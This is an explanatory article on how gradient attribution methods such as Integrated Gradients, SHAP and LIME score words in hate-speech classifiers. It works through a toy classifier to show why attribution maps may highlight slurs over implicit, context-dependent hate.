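# Gradient attributions in hate-speech classifiers: explicit slurs and implicit context

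## Hate-speech classifiers, implicit hate and highlighted words

A hate-speech classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be hate speech. Platforms use these programs to remove posts or pass them to human moderators, and researchers use them to count abuse across millions of comments. The estimate comes without an explanation, so developers often pair it with an attribution, a score for each word that is meant to show how much the word contributed to that prediction. A gradient attribution calculates these scores from the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to its input, which measures how sharply the output changes when the input changes slightly. On hate speech, these scores have a reputation for highlighting slurs and missing the words that carry an implied insult. The reputation may be deserved, but it combines several different complaints,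 some of which have little to do with gradients.

### From a post to a decision

Suppose a hate-speech classifier receives the post "Ruritanians should go home". (Ruritania is a fictional country whose people stand in here for any real group.) A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the classifier works with. It keeps common words whole but splits a rare word such as "Ruritanians" into fragments, so anyone who wants one score per word has to combine the fragments' scores. The classifier then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the list has 768 numbers. A stack of layers mixes the embeddings, so that by the last layer the numbers for "home" also depend on "go" and "Ruritanians". BERT is old but still common in this research. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato,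 Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses only models of this type so that its results can be compared with earlier work.

From the last layer the classifier computes a logit *z*, a number that can take any value and that rises with the evidence for hate. A standard formula squeezes it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. Because the probability changes less at high logits, the effect of deleting a word depends on the starting logit. If the deletion lowers the logit from 2 to 0, the probability falls by 38 percentage points, but if it lowers the logit from 6 to 4, the probability falls by less than 2 points.

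The last step is to set a threshold. A post that scores 0.6 counts as hate if the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and found that the threshold was usually chosen study by study, without documentation. Perspective also scored each text without the surrounding conversation, so a sentence got the same score regardless of who said it or to whom. The service will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

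Large language models can also classify hate speech by writing the label as text. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained two such models to write an explanation along with the label.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

What the score measures depends on the labels in the training data, and researchers have used at least three that are easy to confuse.

*Hate speech* attacks a group or its members as such. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, defined it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or that aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. Their second label, *offensive language*, covers crude talk that does not do this, such as a quoted rap lyric with a [slur] in it. Every one of their roughly 25,000 tweets contained a term from a lexicon of hate speech,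 yet the majority of coders called only 5% of the tweets hate speech and 76% offensive. A listed word is therefore weak evidence of hate on its own, though many of the lexicon's terms are not slurs.

*Toxicity* is broader than hate speech and doesn't have to involve a group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defined it as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. The rating instructions in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) list "identity based negativity" as a separate item, alongside profanity. "The man who planned this junction is an idiot" is toxic but is not hate speech. A courteous sentence about why Ruritanians should not vote can be hate speech with little or no toxicity.

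Civil Comments is a public collection of about 1.8 million comments, and about ten annotators rated each one. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) explains that the value for each class is the fraction of annotators who chose it. A toxicity label of 0.6 therefore means that six in ten annotators rated the comment toxic, but it doesn't measure how bad the comment was.

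These distinctions affect how to interpret highlighted words. If a toxicity classifier highlights a swear word but misses a hateful implication, it may be doing exactly what it was trained to do, and the fault then lies with whoever used it to detect hate. Hartmann and colleagues document that many researchers used Perspective's toxicity score for that purpose without mentioning the mismatch between toxicity and hate.

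### Explicit and implicit hate

Explicit hate uses slurs, overt insults or open threats, while implicit hate relies on implication, stereotype, irony or coded language, often without any offensive word. The standard dataset of implicit hate comes from *Latent Hatred*, by ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021). They collected 4.7 million tweets posted by American hate groups between 2015 and 2017, removed every tweet containing a term from two lists of swear words and hate terms, and had people label a sample of the rest. As a result, only 3.2% of the dataset's hateful posts contain an expletive, compared with 69.8% in the dataset of Davidson and colleagues. Three research assistants then sorted 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets into six categories, plus a remainder of 58.

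| Category | What the post does | Tweets | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casts the majority as the real victim of racism | 1,455 | "Every group gets a parade except mine." |
| Incitement | Flaunts the in-group's power or praises hate groups | 1,176 | "Our people built this town, and our day is coming." |
| Inferiority language | Implies that one group is worth less than another | 241 | "Ruritanians do fine once someone else is in charge." |
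| Irony | Demeans by sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | "Another Ruritanian moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Ties a group to crime, terrorism or a falsehood | 1,032 | "Has anyone met a Ruritanian who pays taxes?" |
| Threats and intimidation | Hints at harm or at the loss of rights | 57 | "Ruritanians should enjoy voting while they can." |

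The categories overlap, and the counts describe hate groups on one platform before many of the accounts lost access to it. Because irony and threats were rare, the team added more examples of both, and of inferiority language, before training their classifiers.

No single word in the table would offend anyone. A reader sees the insult in the bicycle joke only by supplying the stereotype that Ruritanians steal, so it is hard to say which word to highlight. But sometimes a single token does express implicit hate. When ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed, 15% contained a coded symbol, such as a hashtag that abbreviates a white-supremacist slogan. A score for that token could show the hate. Another 19% depended on a relation between clauses, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" suggests "because".

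That model was a BERT classifier from 2021, and it missed 36% of the incitement tweets. Newer systems have not solved the problem. In 2025, Nghiem and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 256 posts per label to separate explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless posts. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.69, a measure that balances misses against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all of them let too much implicit hate through. Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate.

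### Highlighted words and their readers

Readers usually see an attribution as a coloured post. The program shades each word in proportion to its score, for example red for words that pushed the prediction towards hate and blue for words that pushed it away. With a slur added, the joke from the table reads, "Another [slur] moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." The kind of map people complain about would typically show [slur] in deep red, "bicycle" in faint pink and everything else nearly white.

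Developers, auditors and users want different things from highlighted words. A developer looks for faults. If "Ruritanian" is highlighted in "My neighbour is Ruritanian", the classifier has probably learned to associate an identity term, a word that only names a group, with abuse. Borkan and colleagues describe toxicity models that did this with "gay" and "muslim". An outside auditor looks for the same faults but often cannot compute gradients, because a commercial service returns only scores. The auditor can instead use methods such as SHAP and LIME, which alter the input many times and record how the output changes. A user whose post was removed wants to know what was wrong with it.

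Moderators mostly want to work faster, and whether an explanation helps them do so depends on its form. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Highlighting passages and tagging each one's role ("target", "dehumanising comparison") cut the time per post by 7.4%, while a general statement of the violated rule made no difference. The passages and tags came from human annotators, with some deliberate errors mixed in, so the result is an estimate of how much good highlights could help and is little evidence about gradient scores.

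Researchers have more often assumed than shown that highlighting words works for explicit hate and fails for implicit hate. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), for example, write in *Chain of Explanation* that LIME and SHAP can reliably explain explicit hate by highlighting words, but they did not test this. For implicit hate, they turn to written explanations.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be tested for plausibility or faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how closely it matches the reason people would give, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that an explanation can have one without the other.

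Suppose a classifier flags every post that contains "Ruritanians" and ignores all other words. It flags "Ruritanians are pests". An explanation that highlights "pests" is plausible, because that is the insulting word, but unfaithful, because the classifier never used it. Highlighting "Ruritanians" looks wrong, because naming a people is no insult, but it is entirely faithful. This second explanation is more useful, since a developer can see from it that the classifier will also flag "Ruritanians are our neighbours".

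Asking people whether a map looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, and neither can showing that people work better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, although they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the classifier works.

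Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the highlights with human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. They measure faithfulness by deleting words and recording how the model's confidence changes. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are removed (higher is better), and the sufficiency drop is the fall when only the highlighted words are kept (lower is better). These measures can disagree. Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts with human rationales, using the model's attention weights as the explanation. One model's highlights overlapped far better with the rationales (0.539 against 0.141) but had lower comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.479). The same model did better on the sufficiency drop, so the two tests of faithfulness also disagreed. This is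 a known weakness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, that every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

### Four causes of a map dominated by a slur

In the map of the bicycle joke, [slur] is deep red and the other words are nearly white. At least four causes could produce this pattern, and more than one may apply to the same map. Each has its own remedy.

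**The model relies on the slur.** In this case the map faithfully reflects a shallow classifier. The classifier would flag a victim who quotes the slur and pass the version of the joke that says "Ruritanian" instead. Davidson and colleagues' 2017 classifier behaved much like this. The tweets it rated most hateful tended to contain several slurs, and the hateful tweets it classified as harmless tended to contain no hate terms or curse words. But it was a logistic regression that worked largely from counts of words and short phrases, so a network that mixes its tokens through many layers may not behave the same way.

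**The method overstates the slur.** Suppose that replacing [slur] with "Ruritanian" lowers the classifier's confidence only from 0.97 to 0.95. The rest of the joke was then enough for the classifier, and a map with almost all its colour on one word is misleading. The scores from gradient methods can also change with choices made in applying the method, even when the classifier stays the same. One such choice is the uninformative baseline that Integrated Gradients compares with the input.

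**One score per word cannot express how words combine.** A heat map is easiest to trust when each word contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption but do not endorse. Jokes violate this assumption. Suppose the slur adds 1.8 to the logit, and the six words of "I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled" together add another 1.8, but only when all six are present. A method that divides the credit evenly gives each of the six words 0.3. The slur then appears six times as dark as any other word, although the slur and the insinuation added the same amount to the logit. A better gradient would not fix this, because the arithmetic is already correct.

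**The human annotations used to judge attribution maps also favour slurs.** Slurs are easier to mark than implications. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet that their coders had labelled as hate although it used a [slur] to protest against racism, and suspected that the coders had skimmed for offensive words. Careful annotators can produce the same bias. If three annotators all mark [slur], and one also marks "bicycle" while another also marks "thrilled", the usual majority rule keeps only [slur]. The rule in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), which keeps every word that any annotator marked, would keep the other two words as well. Under the majority rule, a map that shows only the slur gets a perfect plausibility score, and a map that also shows the joke scores lower. These scores don't change a finished map, but they do influence which methods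 researchers prefer. Some researchers also train the classifier to direct its attention to the marked words, which can pass the annotators' preference for slurs into the model.

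## How gradient methods assign a score to each word

Gradient methods are easiest to follow on a classifier small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier looks for only three things in a post: a slur (*s*), the name of a target group (*t*) and a derogatory claim (*d*). Each equals 1 if the post contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier computes the logit

z = 4s + 4td − 2

and calls the post hateful if z is above 0. A slur always adds 4. The group and the claim add 4 between them, but only when both are present, because the product *td* is 0 if either is missing. A post with none of the three has a logit of −2, which is a probability of 0.12.

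| Post | Invented example | s | t | d | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Those [slur] Ruritanians are thieves." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 |
| B | "Ruritanians are thieves." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| C | "I'm Ruritanian and a proud [slur]." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The classifier calls all three posts hateful. It is wrong about post C, whose writer belongs to the group and is reclaiming the slur.

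### The plain gradient

Each feature has its own gradient, calculated with the other two held fixed:

∂z/∂s = 4, ∂z/∂t = 4d, ∂z/∂d = 4t

In post A, all three gradients equal 4. In post C, the gradient is 4 for the slur, 0 for the group, and 4 for the derogatory claim, even though the post contains no such claim. The calculation is correct because a gradient measures sensitivity, and the logit would rise steeply if the writer added a derogatory claim about Ruritanians. But someone who reads the gradient as a contribution would attribute the verdict to a claim that isn't in the post.

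Gradient methods differentiate the classifier's output with respect to each word's embedding, whose numbers can vary smoothly. Words themselves are discrete, so the output has no derivative with respect to them. For a post of 20 tokens and a BERT-sized model, which uses 768 numbers per embedding, there are 20 × 768 = 15,360 derivatives. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network, so the plain gradient takes little computation.

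### Gradient times input

In a linear model, such as a logistic regression on word counts, the contribution of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by its value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that practitioners routinely inspect this product to debug linear models, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. Multiplying the two gives

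score of feature i = x_i × ∂z/∂x_i

This removes the problem in post C, where the missing claim now scores 0 × 4 = 0.

Post A shows a different problem. Its scores are 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 12, but its logit is only 8 points higher than that of an empty post (6 against −2). The product counts the joint contribution twice, giving the group 4 points because the claim is there and the claim the same 4 points because the group is there. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores add up correctly only when the model is linear.

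### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) as a remedy. Instead of taking the gradient only at the finished post, IG averages it along a straight path that starts from an uninformative baseline x′ and ends at the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the output to be explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its baseline value and its input value.

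For post A, F is the logit and the baseline is an empty post. All three features equal α along the path. The slur's gradient is 4 at every point, so its average and its score are both 4. The group's gradient is 4d, which equals 4α on this path, so it rises steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The claim's gradient does the same. The scores for the slur, group and claim are therefore 4, 2 and 2. They add up to 8, the difference between the logits of post A and the empty post.

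A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum with the actual change in output and to add steps if the two differ. With 20 steps, post A's group and claim score 2.1 each instead of 2, and the total is 8.2. With a baseline of zero and a single step taken at the post itself, IG equals gradient times input.

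| Post | Plain gradient (s, t, d) | Gradient times input (s, t, d) | IG (s, t, d) | Rise in logit from an empty post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 2 | 8 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| C | 4, 0, 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 4 |

### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted tests that remove the highlighted features and measure how much the output falls. A surprising result could mean that the attribution was bad, that the model was behaving oddly, or that the altered input was unlike anything in the training data, and they found no test that could tell these causes apart. They therefore argued from axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have.

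*Sensitivity* requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. It also requires a score of 0 for any feature that the output never depends on.

*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. A developer who restructures a classifier without changing any of its outputs would not want the highlighted words to change. Gradients satisfy this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use their own rules to pass the output back through the layers, do not. SHAP does, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

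*Completeness* requires that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the post and the baseline. The scores therefore have the same unit as the output, so a score of 2 in post A means 2 points of the logit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of the change in output. Completeness also guarantees the first part of sensitivity, because if only one feature changes, it must receive the whole difference.

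These properties do not determine how to divide a joint contribution. Suppose the path to post A added the slur first, then the group, and the claim last. The group would score 0, because the claim was still missing when the group was added, and the claim would score 4. The total would still be 8. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features. That preference is reasonable, but Sarpong and Commey point out that proofs of this kind fix the type of attribution in advance, so IG still depends on assumptions.

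For hate speech, the larger gap is that none of the axioms covers the classifier's final label. Completeness guarantees that a score of 4 is the largest share of the logit in post A, but it doesn't guarantee that the word was necessary for that label. Sundararajan and colleagues also concede that they have not addressed interactions between features, which include insults that depend on both a group and a claim about that group.

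### Saturation

Plain gradients violate sensitivity when the output has levelled off, which is known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat.

Suppose x is the number of slurs in a post, and one slur already supplies all the evidence the classifier can use. In a post with two slurs, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the slurs produced the entire output. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the gradient along a path from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. A plain gradient heatmap would leave both slurs white, despite the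 method's reputation for highlighting slurs.

The formula that turns a logit into a probability saturates too. The gradient of the probability is

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂x_i

In post A, p(1 − p) is about 0.0025, so each word's gradient falls from 4 to 0.01. In post B, p(1 − p) is about 0.105, so the group and the claim each have a gradient of 0.42. The same two words look 42 times as important in post B, mostly because the classifier is less certain there. On a colour scale shared by both posts, post A would be almost white.

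Rescaling the colours within each post would fix this, because p(1 − p) is the same for every word in a post. It would not fix saturation deeper in the network, where one component may level off and erase the gradient of a single word while other words keep theirs.

IG reduces the problem but still gives different results for the logit and the probability. For post A, the probability rises by 0.88 from the empty baseline, and IG assigns 0.51 of this to the slur and 0.18 each to the group and the claim. The slur's share is 58%, compared with 50% for the logit. It is larger because most of the rise in probability happens in the first half of the path, where the group and the claim are still at partial strength and their gradients are small.

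Saturation also makes the approximation less reliable. If the output changes only on a short stretch of the path, few sampled points fall there, and an approximation with too few steps can miss most of the change. Comparing the sum of the word scores with the actual difference in output between the baseline and the input reveals the error.

Published studies often compute attributions for a class probability. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) applied IG to the probability of the toxic class, using 50 steps. In *HCDIR*, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) applied it to the probability of whichever class the model predicted. When the predicted class is used, a positive score marks evidence of hate only if the model predicts hate. If the model classifies a post as harmless, words with positive scores are those that supported the harmless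 classification.

### The choice of baseline

An IG score explains a difference, so it means little unless the reader knows what the post was compared with. A black picture is an obvious baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings made entirely of zeros. No real text corresponds to these, but training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero can reasonably represent a word that doesn't matter. Singh and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, which are normally added to make posts the same length.

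Researchers also disagree about what the classifier should output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output. Liu and Avci describe a baseline for which the classifier is maximally uncertain. In a two-class hate-speech classifier, a probability near 0 means "harmless" and 0.5 means "undecided", so the attributions explain a change from "harmless" with the first baseline and from "undecided" with the second. The empty post in the constructed model has a probability of 0.12, which fits neither description very well.

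The choice of baseline can change the words' relative scores. Suppose the baseline for post A is a post that names the group but contains neither the slur nor the claim (s = 0, t = 1, d = 0). Its logit is also −2. The group no longer changes along the path, so it scores 0. Because the group is now present throughout, the claim's gradient stays at 4 and its score is 4. The scores for slur, group and claim change from 4, 2, 2 to 4, 0, 4, and the claim is now as dark as the slur on the map. Sarpong and Commey obtain the same shift with a function that is just the product of two features, where moving the baseline changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1.

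Both maps are correct. The one with the empty baseline shows why post A scored higher than an empty post. The other shows why it scored higher than a post that merely mentions Ruritanians, which is probably closer to what a moderator wants to know. When a slur dominates a map, the baseline may therefore be part of the reason, and a reader can't tell how much it contributed if the researcher doesn't report it.

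Another difficulty is that the points on the path between the zero embedding and the embedding of "thieves" are blends that match no word. The classifier was never trained on these blends, so the training data does not constrain its gradients there, but IG still includes those gradients in its average. One response is to average IG over many baselines drawn from the training data. Even when the path starts from a real post, however, the points in between may not resemble real text. With these baselines, the scores also reflect how the post differs from a typical post, which in a hate-speech dataset may itself be abusive.

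### From embedding numbers to one score per word

In the constructed model, each feature is a single number. In a real classifier, IG or gradient times input produces 768 numbers per token, but a heat map shows only one. Researchers usually sum or average the signed numbers, or take their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and gradient times input gave these results for three words:

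| Word | Scores of the three embedding numbers | Signed sum | Signed mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thieves" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| "not" | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| "are" | 3.0, −3.0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 4.25 |

The signed sum ranks "thieves" first and shows that "not" pushed the other way. It preserves completeness, and Liu and Avci use it for that kind of IG score. The mean ranks the words identically, but with real embeddings its scores add up to only 1/768 of the change in output. Both lose the size of effects that cancel. For example, the word "are" has large numbers that add up to almost zero.

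The L2 norm keeps that size but discards the direction. It gives "thieves" and "not" the same colour, although one raised the logit and the other lowered it, and it scores "are" far higher than both. Because norms cannot be negative, they also do not add up to the change in output. A heat map of norms shows which words the classifier was sensitive to, but not which ones counted as evidence of hate.

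Whether the signed sum or the norm is better depends partly on the attribution method. For the plain gradient, the signed sum measures what would happen if all 768 numbers rose by the same amount, a direction that doesn't correspond to any particular word. The norm has a clearer meaning because it measures the steepest possible rise. For IG, the signed sum is the natural choice because it preserves completeness. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tried both the mean and the norm on hate-speech classifiers and found that the mean was considerably worse at exposing biased predictions.

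The scores of word fragments also need merging. Suppose the three fragments of "Ruritanians" score 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2. Their sum is 0.8, their mean 0.27 and their maximum 0.9. If "thieves" is a single token that scores 0.5, "Ruritanians" is shaded darker than "thieves" under the sum or the maximum, but paler under the mean. Singh and colleagues sum the fragments because, they argue, a fragment has no meaning of its own. Summing signed scores also preserves completeness.

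Adding up L2 norms is riskier because every fragment contributes a positive amount, so a word can score higher just by being split into more pieces. In hate speech, tokenisers split rare words such as the names of small groups, new code words and slurs misspelt to evade filters, so these words could look more important than they were.

BERT-type models also place marker tokens at the start and end of each post, and these can receive scores. If the heat map omits them, the scores shown no longer add up to the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided this in their translation example by keeping the markers unchanged in the baseline, which gives the markers a score of 0.

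### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME work from altered copies of the post, so they need no gradients.

SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, if the words of a post are added one at a time in every possible order. In post A the slur always adds 4. The group adds 4 if the claim is already there, as it is in half of the orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so its average is 2. SHAP therefore gives 4 to the slur and 2 each to the group and the claim, the same as IG. A post of 20 words has more than a million possible subsets, so programs usually test a sample of them.

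LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. For post A, fitting the formula to all eight combinations of the three features with equal weight again gives 4, 2 and 2. Fitting it only to the original and the three copies with one feature missing gives 4, 4 and 4, because each single deletion lowers the logit by 4. The scores therefore depend on how "similar" is defined, much as IG's scores depend on the baseline.

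SHAP and IG sometimes disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, IG gives all the credit to the first input because it stays smaller along the whole path, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

SHAP and LIME must query the model on many altered copies of a post, and these copies are often ungrammatical. LIME also doesn't guarantee sensitivity, because the model's output may not change across the copies it samples. IG runs faster but needs access to the model's internals. Adewumi, Sabry and colleagues (2022) mention this difference in speed in *T5 for Hate Speech, Augmented Data and Ensemble*, but they applied IG to a recurrent network and SHAP to the language model T5. Any difference between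 the IG and SHAP maps could come from the models, so comparing the maps doesn't show which method is better.

### High scores and necessary words

In post A, the slur has an IG score of 4, twice that of any other word. Deleting it lowers the logit from 6 to 2, so the post is still classified as hateful. In post B, the words for the group and the claim score 2 each. Deleting either one lowers the logit from 2 to −2, and the post is no longer classified as hateful. The slur is therefore unnecessary for the classification of post A, even though it scores twice as high as the words that are necessary in post B.

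IG correctly divides up the rise in the logit, but the verdict depends only on whether the logit is above 0. Post A's logit was 6, so it could fall by 4 and still be above 0. A moderator who saw only the map would reasonably conclude that the slur got post A removed, and might expect a version without the slur to pass. Post B is that version, and the classifier still flags it. To test directly whether a prediction depends on a word, researchers estimate the word's necessity, which is the probability that replacing it changes the prediction.

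SHAP would mislead the moderator in the same way, because its scores for these posts are identical. The constructed model proves only that a correctly calculated attribution can mislead like this. It does not represent trained classifiers, which may rely on slurs far more heavily or combine words in ways that no short formula can describe.

Post C is the reverse case. IG gives 4 to the slur and 0 to the group, and deleting the slur does change the classification, since the logit falls from 2 to −2. The classifier flagged the post because of the slur alone, so the attributions are faithful even though the classification is wrong.

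Liu and Avci found a similar case in a trained model in 2019. Their convolutional network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, and IG assigned most of the score for the first sentence to the word "gay". The two probabilities support this attribution, since the sentences differ only in that word. Newer models have the same fault to some degree. When Wang and colleagues replaced one group's name with another's, the predictions of both BERT and Qwen3, a language model released in 2025, shifted.

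## What the highlights show on explicit, implicit and misclassified posts

Few experiments directly test whether highlights on trained classifiers favour slurs over context. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied SHAP and IG to the same toxicity classifier. SHAP concentrated on insults, while IG spread its scores more widely. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about gradients, but the evidence is limited.

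### SHAP and IG on one toxicity classifier

Dhara and Sheth trained RoBERTa-base, a 2019 refinement of BERT, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000 others. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic.

| Label from annotators | Classifier says harmless | Classifier says toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3,566 | 118 |
| Toxic | 120 | 196 |

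The classifier's accuracy of 0.94 is only slightly higher than the 0.92 that a program would score by never flagging anything, since 92% of the test comments were harmless. The F1 for the toxic class, 0.62, is more informative. The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments, and about the same share of its flags were false alarms.

To compare the explanations, Dhara and Sheth chose examples of correct flags, false positives and false negatives, favouring confident predictions. On correctly flagged comments, SHAP gave high scores to overt insults and emotional vocabulary. In one comment that called a man a moron, told him to do his "damn job" and mocked his selfies, a handful of tokens accounted for most of the prediction. IG gave weight to a broader range of words, including structural ones. Dhara and Sheth interpret this as sensitivity to context, but note that a moderator can't easily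 see what drove the decision when no word stands out.

But a diffuse map doesn't show that IG found context that mattered to the classifier, because randomly scattered scores would also look diffuse. To show that, the researchers would have needed to change the highlighted context and check that the classifier's output changed too. They ran no faithfulness test of this kind and did not compare the maps with human rationales. They acknowledge that their evaluation was qualitative and limited to one dataset.

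The paper prints IG scores for only one comment, a harmless one that the classifier correctly labelled harmless with a probability of 0.997. The highest scores were for "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165), and "http" was also in the top eight. If these scores explain the predicted class, they mark evidence that the comment was harmless, so they don't show how the classifier handles slurs or implied insults. The top eight scores also add up to 1.04, more than the predicted probability. Other tokens may have had negative scores, or the scores may not be in units of probability. The paper doesn't specify the baseline or which output the scores explain.

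A summary table in the paper describes the attributions as spread over several tokens for correct flags, concentrated on one isolated word for false positives, and weak and diffuse for false negatives. It does not name the method behind each description. The description of correct flags fits IG, and the one of false positives fits what the paper's text reports about SHAP. If the description of false positives also applies to IG, then IG's attributions are not always diffuse.

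The remaining evidence is an observation of one model on selected comments. It gives a reason not to assume that gradient methods always focus narrowly on insults, but it doesn't establish that they capture context.

### Why false negatives are harder to interpret than false positives

Dhara and Sheth's example of a false positive is a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". They report that on such comments SHAP sometimes attributed the prediction to a single trigger, such as a swear word or political jargon. It is debatable whether this comment is a classifier error, since it does mock someone, and its non-toxic label means only that fewer than half of the annotators found it toxic.

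A false positive is still fairly easy to investigate. Something in the comment must have raised the classifier's output, and a harmless comment usually contains few words that could have done so. A developer can replace the highlighted word and see whether the flag disappears. If it does, the highlight marks a real weakness in the classifier.

The attribution map for a false negative may be blank. One example is the bicycle joke, "Another Ruritanian moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." The constructed classifier from the previous section has no feature for insinuation, so it detects only that the joke names a group and computes a logit of −2, the same as for an empty post. IG gives every word a score of 0. This blank map is perfectly faithful, because the bicycle had no influence on the decision. It is therefore evidence that the classifier misses context, not that IG does.

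Trained classifiers fail in this way too. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, trained RoBERTa classifiers on abusive comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on anti-Asian tweets about it. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments reached an F1 of 0.69 on a dataset in which 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, but only 0.27 on one in which 8% were. The two datasets also use different definitions of abuse, so explicitness may not account for the whole gap. One tweet that the pre-pandemic classifiers labelled harmless called the virus "chinavirus" and described it as a Chinese attack. The word did not occur in their training data, so a map of that decision is unlikely to show it as strong evidence of hate.

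Some false negatives are more informative. Suppose the constructed classifier had a feature for insinuation, worth 1.5 points. The joke's logit would rise to −0.5, a probability of 0.38, and the classifier would still classify it as harmless. IG would give the insinuation 1.5 and everything else 0. The map would show that the classifier had detected the insult but given it too little weight. A developer could fix this by retraining or by lowering the threshold.

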